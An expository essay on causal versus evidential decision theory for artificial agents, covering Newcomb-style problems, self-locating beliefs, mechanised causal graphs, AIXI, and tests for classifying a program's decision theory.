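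Neal is cautious about extending his argument to artificial agents. He notes that a predictor could easily get a perfect forecast by copying a program's state and running it on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings. But he doesn't know whether two identical runs would amount to two conscious beings or one, and he thinks the right decision for such an agent may differ from the one for a human. A program still needs a value for w, though with the usual payoffs any value above 0.001 gives the same choice.

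### Several simulations

The number matters more when no single simulation determines the forecast. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Suppose every instance takes one box with probability p, using its own source of randomness. An agent has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, and its choice then changes the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree:

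Causal gain from one-boxing = (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero at p = 0.99983, which also gives the real participant the highest average payoff, $1,000,000.08. Neal takes the extra eight cents to refute the idea that all the instances are one person who must make one choice. But someone who intervenes on the algorithm can let its output be a lottery instead of an act, and would then choose the same p.

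Uncertainty about which instance it is makes the good policy stable for a CDT agent, but it leaves a very bad one, always taking two boxes, stable too. If p is 0, the other two simulations never disagree, so the agent's choice can't change the forecast, and the formula gives a gain of −$250 from one-boxing. An agent that is sure every instance will take two boxes therefore takes two as well, and the real participant gets $1,000.

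### Beliefs that support the best policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether this approach works in general. They look for self-locating beliefs (credences about which instance one is) under which CDT permits the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. They judge "best" evidentially, counting everything that varies with the policy, whether or not the policy causes it.

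Their simplest extension is to a predictor that is only 75% accurate. One can model it as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. This gives three possible situations: being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails.

This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell the awakenings apart. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at 1/2, which gives the simulation a credence of 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three situations a credence of 1/3. Cooper and colleagues use a general version of thirding:

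Credence in being in situation s = expected number of times s occurs / expected number of decisions in total

With the usual payoffs, a CDT agent takes one box under either rule. The rules lead to different choices if the transparent box holds $400,000. Always one-boxing then averages $750,000 and always two-boxing averages $650,000, so one-boxing is the better policy. An agent that follows the halfer rule calculates the gain from one-boxing as 0.25 × $1,000,000 − 0.75 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so it takes both boxes. An agent that follows the thirder rule calculates a gain of about $66,667, so it takes one box.

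Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if the agent's policy makes a difference only through exact copies of the agent, CDT with general thirding always permits the best policy, in the sense that the policy is ratifiable. CDT permits a policy exactly when the average payoff has a slope of zero or less in the direction of every act. The worst policy can also meet this condition, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth curve too.

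Cooper and colleagues extend this to other agents that resemble the chooser without copying it. In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

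F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This looks nothing like copying, but one can reproduce it exactly with simulations. On each occasion, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, does what the majority do with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation. Let her payoff be 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Cooperating in a simulation adds 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) to her expected payoff, while cooperating in reality lowers it by 2:

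Causal gain from cooperating = (6/7) × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Does CDT permit it? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

CDT permits the best policy, a probability of about 0.88, but it also permits the worst possible policy, a probability of about 0.36. The theorem therefore justifies the best policy for a CDT agent once it expects to follow that policy, but doesn't give a program a way to find it. A program that picks among the permitted policies by comparing their average payoffs is already choosing its policy in advance.

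Simulations can exactly reproduce the way the other agent's policy depends on one's own only if that dependence can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, with no negative coefficients. Using more simulations can approximate any continuous dependence arbitrarily closely, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the real one. If the dependence is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues have a more direct method that doesn't need to assume simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It multiplies the expected number of times a situation occurs by a weight for how strongly the other agent's policy responds to one's own, and specifies what that agent would do if one were "in" its place. They prove that the best policy is always among those that CDT then permits.

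In another version, Dorothea's own medication makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion is √(0.8p + 0.1). Always cooperating is now the best policy. One valid set of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora. Cooperating loses 2 if she is herself and gains an average of 0.6 if she is Theodora, so it is better by (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

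The method assumes that different instances randomise independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that it needs this assumption. It fails for some dependences with sudden jumps, such as might arise with a predictor that fills the box only if the agent is certain to take it alone. Cooper and colleagues also prove that in at least one problem, CDT can't permit the single best policy under any self-locating beliefs that meet two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and regard its act as making that copy more likely to do the same. Second, it must give no credence to situations that never occur.

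A predictor that reads source code raises a further difficulty because it may calculate the probability of each act directly instead of sampling acts from simulations. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of their approach in which the simulated agent's whole policy, not just its act, determines the forecast. They found that its advice neither matched the best policy nor seemed intuitive.

These credences are also awkward to store in a program that uses its beliefs for anything besides choosing between acts. Many different sets of weights support the same policies, so evidence couldn't confirm Dorothea's 5/6. If she treated it as an ordinary credence, she would pay up to 83 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is Theodora and nothing otherwise. A programmer can exclude the number from Dorothea's bets, but her choices and her bets will then rest on different beliefs about who she is.

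## Judging whether the finished agent follows causal decision theory

Dorothea and the participant in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem both compare their acts by causal effects, yet Dorothea may cooperate with her twin and the participant takes one box. Someone who saw only their choices would probably call them evidential agents, while someone who read their calculations would call them causal. One can apply at least four tests to a finished program:

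- The intervention test asks whether the program values an act with do(a), or something equivalent, instead of conditioning on the act.
- The physical-act test asks whether the variable it intervenes on is one physical event, the output of one machine at one time.
- The fixed-causes test asks whether the causes of the act keep their probabilities while the program compares acts.
- The verdict test asks whether the program makes the choices that causal decision theorists usually recommend, such as taking both boxes, smoking in the smoking lesion problem and defecting against a copy.

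### Why verdicts are not enough

The verdict test is the easiest to run because it doesn't require access to the code, but it gives both false positives and false negatives. An evidential agent that has observed every direct cause of its act learns nothing about the opaque box from its choice, so it takes both boxes and passes the test, although it never intervenes on anything. A causal agent that has signed the early contract takes one box to avoid the penalty, and so fails.

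A tester can sometimes identify the evidential agent by hiding information from it. In the example of the lesion that causes a craving, the causal and evidential agents choose differently only when they don't know whether they have the craving. This test works only if the tester can control what the program observes about itself, which is difficult if the program can read its own memory.

Causal decision theorists also disagree about some of the verdicts. *ecl potential objections and faq* quotes a case from Arif Ahmed in which you must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that earlier events have already ensured that you will choose Bet 2.

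| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether or not P is true, and Ahmed argues that any causal decision theory "worthy of the name" would recommend it. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. A reader replies that there is no case for Bet 1, because taking Bet 2 makes P true. A program that holds the past fixed will choose Bet 1, and one that holds the laws of nature fixed will choose Bet 2. A tester who counted only Bet 1 as the causal answer would be taking one side of the dispute about determinism.

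### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, classify decision theories by the calculation they perform. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the act, the forecast and the payoff, and needs a vague "predisposition" node to explain why the act and the forecast are correlated. A mechanised graph replaces the predisposition node with a mechanism node for each variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the act is the agent's decision rule, and it plays a similar role to Sjölander's variable for the agent's decision theory.

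In the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the act and from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the forecast. The payoff depends on the act and the forecast. Three theories then differ in which node they use and what they do to it:

EDT value of act a = E(U given that the act is a, and the agent's observations)

CDT value of act a = E(U given do(act = a), and the agent's observations)

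FDT value of rule r = E(U given do(rule = r))

Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that its rule is to take one box or to take two, and the predictor reads the rule with 99% accuracy.

| Theory | What happens to the credence in a one-boxing rule | P(full) for one box | P(full) for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Rises to 1 or falls to 0, because the act is evidence of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
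| CDT | Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FDT | The intervention sets the rule directly | 0.99 | 0.01 |

EDT and FDT compute the same probabilities in different ways. The fixed-causes test separates CDT from both, because the decision rule is a cause of the act. The intervention test separates only EDT from the other two.

MacDermott and colleagues also sort theories by whether they use the agent's observations. An "updateful" theory chooses an act and conditions on what the agent has observed. An "updateless" theory chooses a rule and doesn't condition on any observation, so the agent does what it would have committed itself to beforehand. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

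| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent, large one full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

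Five of the six theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, including updateless CDT, which relies entirely on physical causation. An agent following updateless CDT takes one box because its rule physically influences the forecast. It defects against a copy because the two players' rules are separate physical objects, even though the same source code produced both. Altering the compiled program on one machine wouldn't change the program on the other. An agent following FDT instead considers what would happen if the source code compiled differently everywhere, which would change the copy's rule too.

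Testing an agent on all three problems is therefore much more informative than testing it on one, but it still doesn't identify the agent's decision theory. EDT and updateful FDT agree on all three, though MacDermott and colleagues expect them to disagree about the blackmail letter described earlier. An evidential agent with enough self-knowledge can also match CDT on all three.

A tester who can read the program's stored values as well as its choices can also check those values against experiments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about rules and half the agents would normally take one box. Agents randomly assigned to take one box would average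 $500,000, and those assigned to take both would average $501,000. If the experimenter instead assigned rules before the forecast, the averages would be $990,000 and $11,000. The program's stored values should resemble the first pair of averages if it intervenes on its act, and the second if it intervenes on its rule.

### When a problem is well defined

A verdict on the agent means little if the test problem is inconsistent. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and a predictor said to be 99% accurate fills the large one if it forecasts that the agent will take that box alone. An agent could take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one box, it fills the large box and the agent takes both; if it forecasts two, it leaves the large box empty and the agent takes only that one. The predictor is always wrong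 about this agent, so it can't be 99% accurate as the problem states.

The contradiction appears in the graph as a loop, because the act depends on the forecast and the forecast depends on the act. One solution is to forbid rules that lead to the contradiction. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the forecast depend on the agent's rule instead of its act. For example, the predictor might forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The agent with the contrary rule would take both boxes, so an accurate predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent then takes one box without falsifying the forecast. In general, the forecast can depend on the rule in any way, and the act can depend on the forecast in any way, without creating a contradiction or a loop in the graph.

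Their principle is a useful check on a test suite, but applying it changes the problem. If a tester meant the predictor to forecast the act itself, the revised version may no longer measure the same thing. The principle also leaves a causal agent without a stable act in Death in Damascus, because the instability comes from the agent's reasoning and arises even when the graph has no loop.

### Is AIXI a causal agent?

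AIXI, the idealised learner that feeds its acts to programs representing possible environments, gives shorter programs more weight at the start. It then updates the weights by how well each program predicted the observations:

AIXI: weight of program h is proportional to (starting weight of h) × P_h(observations given acts)

The programs assign no probabilities to acts, so AIXI never treats an act as evidence about which program is correct. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this mixture of programs "explicitly causal". They compare it with "joint AIXI", whose hypotheses predict acts as well as observations:

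Joint AIXI: weight of h is proportional to (starting weight of h) × P_h(acts and observations so far, followed by the act under consideration)

When the agent considers an act, hypotheses that predicted it now gain weight, so Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory. They also prove that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictions don't converge to the truth, even in an environment where every observation repeats the preceding act. AIXI learns this environment whatever the acts are. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the sequences that cause the failure. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 removes the failure for deterministic environments.

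Wyeth and Hutter also describe a third mixture, which includes hypotheses about acts but, like AIXI, updates their weights only on observations. They say it seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, while evaluating them by CDT's standards. A learner therefore doesn't have to follow either theory entirely.

In a long forum dispute about what AIXI would do in Newcomb's problem, one side argues that it would take both boxes. AIXI would have good evidence that the world obeys ordinary physics, so it would give most weight to programs in which the opaque box is already full or empty. In each such program, taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. On this view, AIXI can't represent the fact that its own formula explains both its act and the forecast, because every program receives the act as an outside input.

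The other side replies that AIXI's definition doesn't require a program to settle the box's contents before the act. The program only has to produce observations in the right order, and the agent looks into the box only after choosing. So a program can leave the contents open until it receives the act, or it can fix a forecast at the start and stop producing output if the act doesn't match. These participants argue that if AIXI is convinced the predictor is reliable, it must give such programs enough weight to make one-boxing better.

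Their opponents answer that these programs are needlessly complicated, because a physical account of the predictor already explains its success at predicting other people, and a special rule for AIXI makes the program longer.

How much longer matters. Let c be AIXI's credence in programs that match the contents to its act, and suppose they do so perfectly. Then:

Gain from one-boxing = c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

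AIXI takes one box if c exceeds 0.001. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. Suppose there is one program of each kind. If the matching program is nine bits longer than the other, its credence is 1/513, which is high enough. If it is ten bits longer, its credence is 1/1,025, which is slightly too low. The difference in length depends on the programming language used to write the hypotheses, and AIXI's definition allows many languages.

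Experience can outweigh a larger penalty. Suppose AIXI has played many times, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both in no simple pattern, and the contents have always matched its act. A program that fills the box independently of the act would match it only by chance, so each round doubles the relative weight of the matching program. A twenty-bit penalty then takes about twenty rounds to overcome. But if AIXI always takes both boxes, it always finds the opaque box empty, and a program in which that box is always empty explains this equally well. The two-boxing side is therefore right that AIXI could keep taking both boxes, but wrong if it means that AIXI's definition guarantees this.

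### Why AIXI's model can't separate CDT from EDT

The dispute about AIXI's choice is partly separate from the question of what to call it. Everitt and colleagues contrast CDT and EDT with Savage decision theory, named after the statistician Leonard Savage. This theory starts from a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each act, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. One could obtain this function from P(e given a) or from P(e given do(a)), and one can't tell which was used from the function alone.

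The same is true of each of AIXI's programs. Calculating EDT's value for an act requires P(s given a), the probability of a hidden state given the act. Calculating that probability requires P(a given s), a rule for how the state influences the act, which AIXI's programs don't have. Without this rule, do(a) also has nothing to delete.

One could add the missing probabilities by giving AIXI a separate set of hypotheses about its own policy. If these are independent of the hypotheses about the environment, conditioning on an act leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged:

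P(environment given act) = P(environment) × P(act) / P(act) = P(environment)

Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting mixture is equivalent to AIXI's, apart from a constant factor in the weights. An evidential agent that believes its policy is independent of its environment would therefore make essentially the same calculations as AIXI. AIXI can be called causal because of how it treats its acts, but it can also be called an evidential agent with this unusual belief about itself.

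Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to doubt that belief. Agents may behave alike because they share an origin, as copies of the same AI model do, or because they independently found similar solutions to a task. A universe containing similar agents also takes fewer bits to describe, because one description can cover several agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent favours short descriptions of whole universes, its policy always carries some information about its environment. P(environment given act) can then differ from P(environment), and the designer again has to choose between causal and evidential values. Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential values, and they associate CDT with agents that treat their policies as separate from the world.

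### Applying the tests

| Agent | Intervention test | Physical-act test | Fixed-causes test | Verdict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Passes in effect, since the act is an input | Unclear, since each program decides what the input controls | Can't be applied, since the model has no causes of the act | Depends on the weights of its programs |
| Sequential CDT agent | Passes | Passes | Passes for the current step only | Passes if the hidden state includes the box's contents and the money arrives at once |
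| Ratifying agent | Passes | Passes | Passes within each comparison | Takes two boxes, but may find no acceptable act in other problems |
| Two-arm controller | Passes in effect | Fails, since one output moves both arms | Can't be applied without a model of the output's causes | Takes one box with the linked model and two with the fixed model |
| Algorithm-level agent | Passes | Fails | Fails, since it sets a cause of the physical act | Takes one box and cooperates with a copy, but smokes |
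| Agent unsure whether it is simulated | Passes | Passes, though it doesn't know which event is its act | Passes | Takes one box if it cares about the real participant's money |
| Evidential self-predictor | Fails | Fails, since it doesn't intervene | Fails | Cooperates with a copy |

The agent that is unsure whether it is simulated fails only the verdict test, and this seems to be a fault in the test. Its unusual choice comes from that uncertainty, which a causal agent can have. If it learned that it was the real participant, it would take both boxes.

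The algorithm-level agent fails every test except the intervention test. The do(a) operation is only a method of calculation that a programmer can apply to any node, so using it doesn't show that a program follows CDT as philosophers understand it. The physical-act test adds the missing requirement, but it excludes Spohn's agent, which intervenes on an earlier decision and uses only ordinary causal arrows. A defender of Spohn could reasonably ask why the last event before the arm moves should have special status.

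The ratifying agent is harder to classify because it updates on its choice before comparing acts by intervention. Joyce's account of CDT also requires an agent to use what it learns from deliberating, so there is a good case for calling this a CDT agent if each comparison is causal. The case is weaker if the agent ranks the acceptable acts by how good the news of having chosen each one would be.

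The fixed-causes test comes closest to capturing the disagreement between CDT and EDT, but a program should pass it in every model it might use. The evidential agent passes when it has observed all the causes of its act, but fails when one of them is hidden. The sequential CDT agent passes only until its act becomes part of the history, so a designer should make the repair described earlier before calling it causal.

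### Who gets to use the name?

In another forum discussion, a software engineer argued that a program is already a causal decision maker if it predicts the results of its acts and picks the act with the best predicted result. Philosophers didn't invent the idea of choosing acts by their consequences. On this view, that idea is the core of CDT, and philosophers added assumptions about which events count as "my act".

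The opposing participant replied that philosophers formalised and named CDT, and that a theory that accepts backward causation and recommends taking one box is a different theory, even if it is useful. The engineer partly conceded this, suggesting that philosophers could keep the name and programmers could use another for the agents they build, but added that philosophers' own versions of CDT differ.

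The engineer's definition, "choosing by consequences", is too broad. An evidential agent also predicts an outcome for each act and picks the act with the best prediction, so the definition covers both theories unless it specifies how the program separates consequences from other correlations. If the opposing definition requires two-boxing, it is too narrow, because Spohn and Neal both defend taking one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem while keeping ordinary causation, and they regard their arguments as applications of CDT.

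Supporters of FDT similarly disagree about whether to call it a version of CDT. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a version of CDT that chooses rules instead of acts and uses logical instead of physical causation. One online account likewise calls it a causal decision theory in that sense, but warns that calling it a variant of CDT will confuse most people, because so many of its recommendations differ from those of CDT's advocates. The warning is sensible, because someone who hears that a program "implements CDT" will expect it to take both boxes and defect against its copy, and may rely on that expectation when deciding where to use it. A designer can avoid the confusion by stating which variable the program intervenes on, when it intervenes, and which causes it holds fixed.
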